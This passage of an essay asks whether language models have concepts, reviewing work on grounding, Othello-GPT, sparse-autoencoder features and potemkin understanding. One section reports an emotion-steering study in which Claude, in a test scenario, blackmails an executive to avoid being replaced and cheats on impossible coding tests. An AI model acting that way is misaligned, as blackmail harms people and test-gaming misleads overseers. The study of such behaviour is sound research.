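Some people argue that text-only language models can't think at all, because thought requires senses and these models have none. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the premise that thought requires senses. He recalls a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, in which God creates a man fully formed in mid-air, with his sight covered and his limbs apart so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought that this "floating man" would still know that he existed.

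The floating man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a purer case, an AI system that has never had any senses or even mental images. It thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can apparently conceive of such a system without contradiction. Chalmers takes this as good reason to think such a system is possible, unless something in the nature of thought rules it out.

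The cognitive scientist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz hold that all human concepts, including mathematical ones, have a basis in the senses. Chalmers finds this plausible for RED but not for TWO. He adds that even if it were true of people, it wouldn't follow that the same is true of every possible thinker. A critic could still object that we can conceive of impossible things. Before anyone knew chemistry, for example, people could easily have conceived of water without hydrogen. Chalmers accepts that thought might likewise have a hidden nature, but says that nobody has found a convincing candidate that ties it to the senses.

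If a thinker without senses could also read and write, it would have many more concepts. It could acquire OBAMA from sentences about Obama, as people do from newspapers. But Chalmers thinks it would have RED only in the partial way that Mary does in her room, by relying on other speakers or by knowing how colours are related. He claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from being thinkers of this kind, not that they are.

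In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers gave a quicker reply to the argument from missing senses: models that take images or control robots already have something like senses and bodies. This reply may not be enough for RED, because images, like text, reach the model as numbers. Chalmers says that models that take images might possess RED fully if they have sensory experience, but it is far from obvious that they do.

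### Understanding "kick" without legs

Defenders of embodied cognition hold that thinking draws on the systems we use for perceiving and moving. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* reviews their evidence. Reading about actions activates the motor cortex, and in one well-known finding, the word "kick" activated the areas associated with the legs. Reading about colours activates areas of the brain that process colour. Such language can also affect how people respond to colours and movements.

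Much of this evidence is correlational, as the same review points out. Motor cortex activity might be part of understanding "kick". It might also help without being necessary, or follow once the reader has understood the word, as someone might feel hungry after reading a menu.

The strong embodied view says that having the concept KICK requires a link to the bodily mechanism for kicking. The American athlete Zion Clark was born without legs, so he has never kicked a ball and has no mechanism for moving his legs that the concept could draw on. But he can understand a report that someone kicked the winning penalty. He knows what the player did, what the goalkeeper tried to prevent and why the crowd cheered. If the strong view were right, he would lack KICK, and it is far more plausible that the view is wrong.

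Its defenders could make the weaker claim that a thinker must have some body. Clark moves his arms and has seen people kick, so he may understand the word through these other experiences, which a chatbot can't do. But the original evidence linked "kick" specifically to the legs. If someone can have the concept KICK without legs, that evidence doesn't show that the concept requires a body of any kind, so the weaker claim needs its own argument.

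Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence requires a link to some external reality but not a body, since an agent could act and learn from the results in a purely digital environment. They accept that physical intuition may require a body. An agent without one might then be intelligent but a poor judge of whether a kick would hurt.

Clark's example doesn't refute the weaker form of the embodied view, which holds that perception and movement shape many human concepts without being essential to them. Most people probably draw on their experience of kicking when they read about a penalty. But the weaker view is a claim about how people usually think, so it doesn't rule out having KICK in some other way.

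### A missing concept or a different conception?

Suppose the user with poison ivy asks whether the patches should be red. A good answer would be that they often are, but that the rash may look purple or brown on dark skin, so the user should also check for swelling and blisters. A chatbot that reasons like this can apply what it has learned about red to a new case, and a user could correct its mistakes about red just as a user corrected it about "tattoo".

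All of this is equally compatible with two descriptions. The chatbot may have RED but an unusual conception of it, which includes facts about wavelengths and medical advice but no memory of a sunset. Or it may have only BOOK RED and lack a second concept. Both descriptions predict the same answers in the conversation, so we can't decide between them by asking the chatbot more questions about colour. The difference between its ratings and ours doesn't settle the matter either, since people's conceptions also differ from one another.

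The choice depends on whether having RED requires having had an experience of red. Someone who thinks it does should say that a text-only chatbot lacks the concept, however well it advises people about rashes. They should say the same of a model that accepts photographs as input, unless the model has conscious experiences when it processes them. Someone who agrees with Ball should say that the missing experience affects only the chatbot's conception of red. On that view, a chatbot that can think and can borrow words from other speakers can have RED without having seen the colour.

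## The Golden Gate Bridge and desperation: concepts found inside a model

Researchers can look inside the network that produces a chatbot's answers. They can record the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, change some of them and run the network again, with a precision that nobody can match in a living brain. They call this mechanistic interpretability.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a driver named Maha to explain why behaviour alone is not enough to show how a task was done. Maha is driving home by a memorised route when she has to collect her children from a school she has never driven to from there. She gets to the school, but she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead there.

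### Carrying information and using it

A map of Toronto represents the city's streets because it carries information about them and people use that information to get around. In Yetman's account, a state inside a language model represents something if it meets the same two conditions. For Yetman, use requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and that the state is one of the causes of that behaviour.

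Information has a precise definition here:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains if you already know Y. If half of the messages to a clinic are about rashes, whether the next one is about a rash has an entropy of 1 bit. A state in the clinic's chatbot that is active for exactly those messages carries 1 bit of information about the topic, while a state that is active at random carries none.

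Almost everything carries information about something. The map of Toronto also carries information about the ink its printer had available, but it represents only the streets, because nobody uses it to learn about ink. Someone who mopped up spilled milk with the map would be using the map but not the information it carries.

Harding (2023), as summarised in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), adds that a state must in principle be able to misrepresent. Yetman leaves this condition out, partly because a map that is wrong about everything except the highways works perfectly for a driver who stays on them. Concepts do need the condition, and Butlin's argument about RASH met it by appealing to a state's function.

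### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat a list of a thousand numbers as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that responds to one entity, property or theme.

A probe is a small separate program that tests whether activations carry information about something. Yetman gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. To find out whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input, researchers feed that layer's activations to a probe, which guesses "English" or "French", and they adjust the probe after each error. If it ends up guessing well, the information is there. The simplest probes are linear, and compute a single score:

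w · x + b

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the direction the probe has learned, and *b* shifts the dividing line. A positive score means the property is present.

A successful probe can mislead in two ways. A powerful probe may work out something that the network could never extract, so researchers keep probes simple. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can. A probe may also detect the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Meta's LLaMA model, and the probes were right 72 to 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers tested them on negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original statements. *Probing Classifiers*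 (2021) warns more generally that what a successful probe shows is less obvious than it seems. A failed probe shows even less, because another one might succeed.

Probes also can't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers change the state and check whether the network's behaviour changes as they would expect from the state's supposed content.

### A board that nobody showed the network

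Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict Othello moves, passed both tests. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without the rules or a board, and learned to continue them. Its moves were legal 99.99 per cent of the time.

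To check whether the model had memorised sequences of moves, Li and colleagues retrained it without a quarter of all possible games. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. A look-up table couldn't do that, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, reports that linear probes failed at first, while more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. A sceptic could still say that the board was in the network only as jet streams are in a climate model, where an expert can pick them out in the output but no part of the model stands for one. Nanda and colleagues answered this by probing for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and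 linear probes then read almost every square correctly.

Both teams also altered the network's internal record of the board, by switching a disc's colour or erasing a disc, and the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is strong evidence that the network uses this record, because the researchers changed one particular fact and could work out in advance which moves should follow.

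Other researchers found that the same network contains many narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. It also has "clock neurons", which track how far the game has gone and raise the probability of moves that are common late on, such as those at the edge. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on its internal board and more on such shortcuts.

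These findings are compatible with the model having an internal board. A state can represent the board even if a collection of rules of thumb updates it, because the two conditions concern what the state carries and does, not how elegantly the network computes it. But the findings do limit what we can infer from a legal move, since either the internal board or a shortcut may have produced it.

### Finding the bridge

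Researchers who study Othello-GPT know what to look for, but nobody has a list of what a large language model represents. Its activations are also hard to read, because a model can store more features in a layer than the layer has numbers. It does this by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so any single number contributes to many features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, dealt with this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models at the time. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large stock:

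x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The direction of feature *i* is *dᵢ*, and *fᵢ(x)* is how active the feature is. Most features have zero activity on any given input. The term *b* is the same for every input, and x̂ is an approximation of the original activations *x*. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate approximations and for too much feature activity, so it learns to describe each input with few features. The largest of their three autoencoders had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at any one token.

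According to Anthropic, one of these features responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. This shows that the feature is sensitive to the bridge, but a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to this text and these photographs.

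Templeton and colleagues therefore checked how specific the feature was. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text at about 1,000 of the feature's activations fitted the proposed interpretation. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

Finally, they steered the model by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it was an AI and had none. Now it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way and reported that its replies focused on the bridge.

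The memorable steering demonstration is weaker evidence than the altered Othello board. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that a typical passage where the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own ratings. It compares the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes only what happens in extreme cases. The steering also set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a level it never reaches without intervention. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but is weaker evidence of what the feature does in normal use. A more informative test would replace the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge while the model is planning a trip, and check whether the model books a flight to New York.

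### From a feature to a concept

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the bridge feature is a functional analogue of a concept. People describe the bridge in many ways, and what comes next in a text often depends on which bridge it is about. A network can therefore predict the next word better if it treats all these descriptions as being about one thing. Connecting different appearances of a thing is also a large part of what concepts do for people. The feature influences what the model writes, and it can be misapplied, as when Claude described itself as a bridge.

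In Beckmann and Queloz's account, features like these provide conceptual understanding, the lowest of three tiers. At the middle tier, a model connects features into facts. In the simplest case, a strong activation of the bridge feature makes the next part of the network activate a San Francisco feature. Othello-GPT's representation of the board also belongs to the middle tier, as a set of facts that the network updates after each move.

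The highest tier is a grasp of the principle behind many facts. Their main example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. At first it memorised its examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Inside, the researchers found that it was treating each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles with a formula from trigonometry:

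cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

To add 55 and 71, the network in effect turns 55 steps around the circle and then another 71. A full turn is 113 steps, so these 126 steps end at 13, which is the correct answer.

A feature alone is not quite a concept, because a concept must also combine with others. "The bridge is orange and the tower is white" and "the bridge is white and the tower is orange" could activate the same four features, so the model also needs something like the tagging mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt found to track which color belongs to which object. The best candidate for the concept GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE is therefore the feature together with whatever lets the network combine it with other features.

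Beckmann and Queloz also report that language models run many different mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a mechanism that put the sum at roughly 92 with others that determined its final digits, and arrived at 95. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it used one pathway that favoured sports in general and another that led from Jordan to basketball. Other mechanisms recite memorised text. Merullo and colleagues partly separated these from the rest. When they removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

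Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. People, like models, rely on shortcuts, but they think people can also notice and override them. If they are right about models, we may not be able to give a single verdict on how a model uses a word. The same model could use "Golden Gate Bridge" authentically when the feature drives its answer and performatively when it recites a guidebook.

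### Are these the model's own units?

All of this assumes that a sparse autoencoder finds features the model really uses, which researchers still dispute. A larger autoencoder may split a smaller one's single feature into several. A general feature may also fail to activate in cases covered by a more specific one, so a feature for bridges might not respond to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz list these problems, along with features that don't generalise to new text or that researchers misinterpret. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders yield interpretable features even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

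Templeton and colleagues' figures also leave room for doubt. Their autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, so they may have missed up to 35 per cent. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Steering reduces some of these doubts, since a statistical accident would be unlikely to make Claude describe itself as a bridge. But steering would have much the same effect if the autoencoder had found a direction that overlaps with several things the model represents separately. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers are already proposing improvements, while Yetman cites evidence that probes detect representations more reliably.

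Other evidence does not rely on a list of features. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. Given 24 examples, Meta's LLaMA 3 70B was right 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried to mislead it with an example that paired the description being tested with a nonsense label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other words, it gave the right word more often, which a simple look-up table would not do.

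They then compared the internal states that different descriptions produced. The pattern of similarities between concepts stayed almost the same when the examples changed, and the more accurate of the 67 models they tested had similar patterns. LLaMA's pattern also predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 43 per cent for an older method based on single words. This is good evidence that models organise concepts somewhat as people do, although nobody can yet draw up a reliable list of the parts. But like the arrangement of colours in a text-only model, it is evidence about how concepts are related to one another, not about what connects them to the world.

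### How to find 171 emotions

A system might represent an emotion such as desperation, or might itself be in that state. This ambiguity doesn't arise with the Golden Gate Bridge, because a model that represents the bridge is clearly not a bridge.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or a direct synonym. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from each of these averages, and also removed patterns prominent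 in emotionally neutral conversations. This left one direction for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional language. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also formed a pattern familiar from psychology, with pleasant emotions separated from unpleasant ones. The main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, since they expect much simpler systems to show a similar pattern.

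To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64. They then rated each activity from its wins and losses, as chess players are rated. Steering the model with "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

### What steering with "desperate" did

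In another test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. From the company's emails, Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of trials. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering away from it lowered the rate to zero. Steering towards "calm" lowered the rate to zero, and steering away from it raised the rate to 66 per cent. In each case, the steering changed the model's activations by only a twentieth of their typical size.

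The researchers also gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Across seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly increased it. In one task it had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The test lists went up in equal steps, so the steered model checked only a few entries and applied a formula that would give wrong totals for other lists.

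The model's written reasoning on that task showed no sign of desperation. So the "desperate" vector can change what the model does without changing its tone, and it must do more than add desperate-sounding words. When the researchers suppressed "calm" instead, the model cheated just as readily, but it wrote in capitals and its reasoning included a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

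The changes also don't look like the effects of a damaged or generally unhappy model. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. Moderate steering towards anger made it more common, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. But the blackmail test used an early version of the model, because the finished one was too likely to recognise the test. Sofroniew and colleagues add that such behaviour presumably has many other causes, which they did not try to identify.

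### Representing desperation, being desperate and feeling it

A doctor who reads a patient's desperate letter represents the patient's desperation but need not be desperate. A desperate person is in a state that makes drastic options more attractive and usually lasts for a while. Being desperate also feels like something. A machine could represent desperation without being in that state, or be in that state without feeling anything, and the study supports these three possibilities to very different degrees.

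It gives good evidence that the model represents desperation. The vectors carry information about emotions in new situations, and the model uses that information.

The evidence that the model has a state that works like desperation is mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues say that it has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal representation of an emotion causes it to behave as a person with that emotion might. But the vectors mostly track whatever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The "desperate" vector was active when the model read Kyle's plea to keep the affair secret, and again when it planned the blackmail as Alex. The researchers also trained a probe to detect a speaker's lasting mood. It did well on dialogues like those it had learned from, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly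 to passages with little emotion. They point out that a model may not need a lasting state, because it can look back at earlier parts of the conversation.

As for feeling, the experiments show nothing either way, and the researchers say so. They don't claim that Claude feels or experiences anything, or that emotions have a special status inside it. They expect that the same method would find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which nobody takes as a sign that the model is hungry. (What a model reports about its own feelings is a different kind of evidence.)

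The model represents the emotion of whoever is speaking with one direction and the emotion of the other person in the conversation with a nearly unrelated direction. A person uses the same concept, DESPERATE, to think "I am desperate" and "you are desperate". If the model has no component common to both cases, it may have two narrower representations instead of that concept.

Other results from the study make this less worrying. The two sets of directions are organised in much the same way, with fear close to anxiety and far from joy in both. The direction for the current speaker works for users, Claude and characters in stories. When a text describes one friend as calm and another as angry, then later uses "her" for one of them, the vector for that friend's emotion becomes active again. The model can therefore attach an emotion to a particular person, which is part of what Evans's generality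 constraint requires.

### The cause of the words, or the machinery of a performance?

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the assistant as a character the model writes, much as a novelist would. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head to play the part well. A sceptic could accept this and conclude that the emotion vectors are only a means of producing a good performance.

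That would be a good reason to doubt that Claude is desperate, but not that it has the concept DESPERATION. A novelist who can work out what a desperate clerk would do in a situation no earlier novel describes must have the concept, even if the novelist is not desperate.

Having an internal cause doesn't make a use of a word authentic, though. Each reply from Block's giant table of conversations also has an internal cause, the table entry for that reply. The "desperate" vector differs from such an entry because the same vector activates in response to an eviction notice, a failed test and a threat of replacement, and it affects the model's choices as well as its words.

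If anything in Claude has the concept, it seems to be the network rather than the character. The vectors work for every character the model portrays, and they were largely in place before post-training created the assistant. Post-training mostly changed how active they are, with "brooding" and "gloomy" becoming more active and "playful" less.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents a language model from representing the world. Whether a model has concepts similarly depends on what having a concept requires. If it requires only internal states that carry information about the right thing, and that the system can use and recombine in new situations, then Claude very probably has GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE, and there is a good case that it has DESPERATION. Someone may instead hold that a thinker must also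 have been desperate, or have had some direct contact with the world, or be answerable for what it says. On that view, the same experiments explain in detail how a system without the concept performs so well. Better probes could make us more certain about what information a model carries and how it uses that information, but they can't show that this is enough for having a concept.

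## ABAB RHYME: defining a concept and failing to apply it

In a four-line poem with an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o explained this correctly. They then asked it to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

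Experiments on a model's internals can show that it carries some information and sometimes uses it. GPT-4o's poem raises the question of how widely a system must be able to use a concept to have it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human way of understanding rhyme could produce all three of these answers. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

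### What an exam takes for granted

A teacher can usually tell whether a pupil understands a kind of poem by asking a few questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. A pupil who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a formal framework. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

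f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to a text if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have, including all the human misunderstandings. A keystone set is a smallest set of texts that no person could mark correctly without having f*.

Here are three interpretations of HAIKU:

| | The definition "5-7-5" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
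|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person with the 5-8-5 mistake | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model with potemkin understanding | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the only mistake people made about haikus were thinking they follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, the definition alone would be a keystone set, because any person who accepted it would have the right interpretation. The model in the last row accepts the definition, so it would pass an exam that asked only for that, but it marks the poems the same way the mistaken person does.

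Exams written for people therefore test a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. In the paper's notation, the test is valid if F_l, the set of interpretations a model might have, equals F_h, the set a person might have. (It would be enough for F_l to contain no misunderstandings that F_h lacks.) Developers often test models on school and medical exams. A good score predicts good scores on similar questions, but unless models misunderstand concepts as people do, it doesn't show that the model can do the other things a person with that score could do.

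The framework fits haikus better than it fits the ABAB poem. GPT-4o correctly marked "out" and "soft" as not rhyming. Its mistake was in the line it wrote, and writing a line is not the same as marking it valid. If we treat writing the line as marking it valid, then GPT-4o marked the same pair of words both valid and invalid, but an interpretation is a function and can give each pair only one mark. So the poem is better evidence that GPT-4o had no single interpretation of ABAB RHYME than that it had a strange one.

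### Thirty-two concepts

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time.

For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers asked the model to classify examples as genuine or not, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

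The first number is on a different scale from the others. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying to make 1 equal to guessing. The models got 27.5 per cent of these questions wrong. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling inflates the results, but it also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. The models failed 40 per cent of those tasks.

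The averages hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate an example from game theory. Some of these tasks were hard. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A student who understood the concept could still make a mistake filling in the table.

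The models were good at writing examples of psychological biases, and Claude 3.5 never failed. But they were right on only 59 to 69 per cent of the classification questions, which asked whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias. The correct answer was the majority judgment of three psychologists. A model that disagreed with it may have misapplied the concept, or it may have interpreted the post differently.

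Asking for a definition might also be too easy a test. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly to pass. Passing this harder test predicted the model's answers to further questions only modestly better than giving a correct definition alone.

### Models that disagree with themselves

The person with the 5-8-5 mistake is wrong but coherent. To test whether models are coherent, the researchers had nine of them write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. The average incoherence score was 0.22, again on a doubled scale, so the models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers.

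A second, automated procedure started from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to write subtly wrong answers and grade those, so that a model could not do well by approving everything. In one case, Claude correctly identified a pair of second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and marked that answer wrong.

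The models' grades conflicted with their answers 31 per cent of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because every conflict involves at least one mistake, but two mistakes can cancel out. But the bound applies to the share of answer-and-grade pairs that contain a mistake, not to the error rate of each step. If a model made mistakes in 20 per cent of its answers and, independently, in 20 per cent of its grades, the two would conflict 32 per cent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with models that are right about 80 per cent of the time at each step.

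### Has the gap closed?

All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on the models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, on 491 concepts. The models accepted 94 per cent of their own examples as examples and 83 per cent of their own non-examples as non-examples. They contradicted themselves about as often as the models of 2025, but the concepts were different, so this doesn't establish a trend.

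These figures may overstate the models' consistency, since a model that always answered "yes" to both questions would have scored perfectly. In another test, the models wrote a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation and then had to judge whether the explanation was incomplete. They agreed with themselves 46 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. The person with the 5-8-5 mistake, for example, would do very well on a test of consistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified, even after they controlled for general medical knowledge. This was a difference between models, and consistency did not predict which concepts a given model would get wrong.

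Researchers have found a similar gap in how models reason about people's minds. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 very short stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. The best models, including GPT-5, correctly answered questions about what a character knows more than 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and most of the others did at least 30 per cent worse at predicting what the character would do. Only o1-preview scored above 80 per cent on those predictions, and people were more consistent across the three questions.

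*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used these stories to test whether models lack the ability to apply what they recognise, or have it and fail to use it. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recognised what characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so Llama wasn't guessing. In most stories it predicted what the character would do if they had known the hidden fact, for example if Mary had known what was in the can.

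A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's score to 63.2 per cent, and a little extra training on answered questions raised it to 69.7. So Llama failed partly because it didn't use information that it could use when reminded of it. Worked examples raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0 per cent, but lowered its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0. Saxena and colleagues caution that improvement with help doesn't prove the knowledge was there all along, since the help may have supplied some of it. They tested only three fairly small models, and on other sets of stories the gap was much smaller or reversed.

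Larger models have the gap too. *DialToM* (2026) tested 14 models on inferring the mental states of people in a conversation and on using those states to forecast what would happen next. All 14 were better at inferring. Gemini 3 Pro had the most consistently narrow gap among the models that could do the task. (Llama 3.1 8B had a smaller gap on one set of conversations, but only because it was close to guessing on both tasks.) *EnactToM* (2026) found that several models were much better at answering questions about a partner's beliefs than at completing a shared task that depended on them. According to *ToMAS* (2026), some leading models can report a partner's beliefs and still score zero on the hardest tasks of this kind.

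There is some evidence of progress. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect at judging where a character believed an object was, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini made many mistakes. But this tests whether a model recognises a belief, which is the easier half of the problem. The gap between stating a concept and applying it had narrowed in some models by the time of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but had not closed. We can infer little from these studies about the models released in autumn 2026.

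Models can also be better at applying a concept than at defining or explaining it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models notice when someone uses a technical term in the wrong context, but are unreliable at judging whether a definition of the term is correct. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models improve the way a compiler translates programs, a task in which they could observe little of what was happening. The models often succeeded but gave the wrong reason for their success. When choosing settings for training another model, where they could observe much more, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it.

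Models did better at acting than at explaining by 31 percentage points in the first case, and better at explaining than at acting by 30 points in the second. With only two domains, the size of this reversal is very uncertain, but the pattern fits the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. It also makes it harder to think that models merely recite definitions with no ability behind them, because they sometimes apply a concept they fail to define.

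### People who think 798 is odd

The blog post's main objection is that people also fail to apply what they can define. Students memorise definitions to pass exams, and the potemkin study didn't test any people on its tasks for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But they picked these examples to make that point, so the examples don't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

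Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, describe people who can say exactly how to tell odd numbers from even ones but often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. Nobody concludes from these mistakes that these people lack the concept EVEN.

The same paper tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday problems. Suppose the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? People often got this wrong, but they did well when they knew the soup had got colder and had to say where it was. They averaged 71 per cent across all the problems, and the same problems were hard for many models. The mistakes weren't just carelessness, because a second group of people tended to repeat their wrong answers later and even defended them.

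This is good evidence against the idea that only a machine could state a rule and then break it. It doesn't show that a person would offer "soft" as a rhyme for "out", or that exams are valid tests for models. GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent on the everyday problems and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90, but some weaker models gave answers that were more like people's. A model can therefore get better at a test without its mistakes becoming more human, and the argument from keystone sets depends on what kind of mistakes it makes.

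### A wrong answer from a system that knows better

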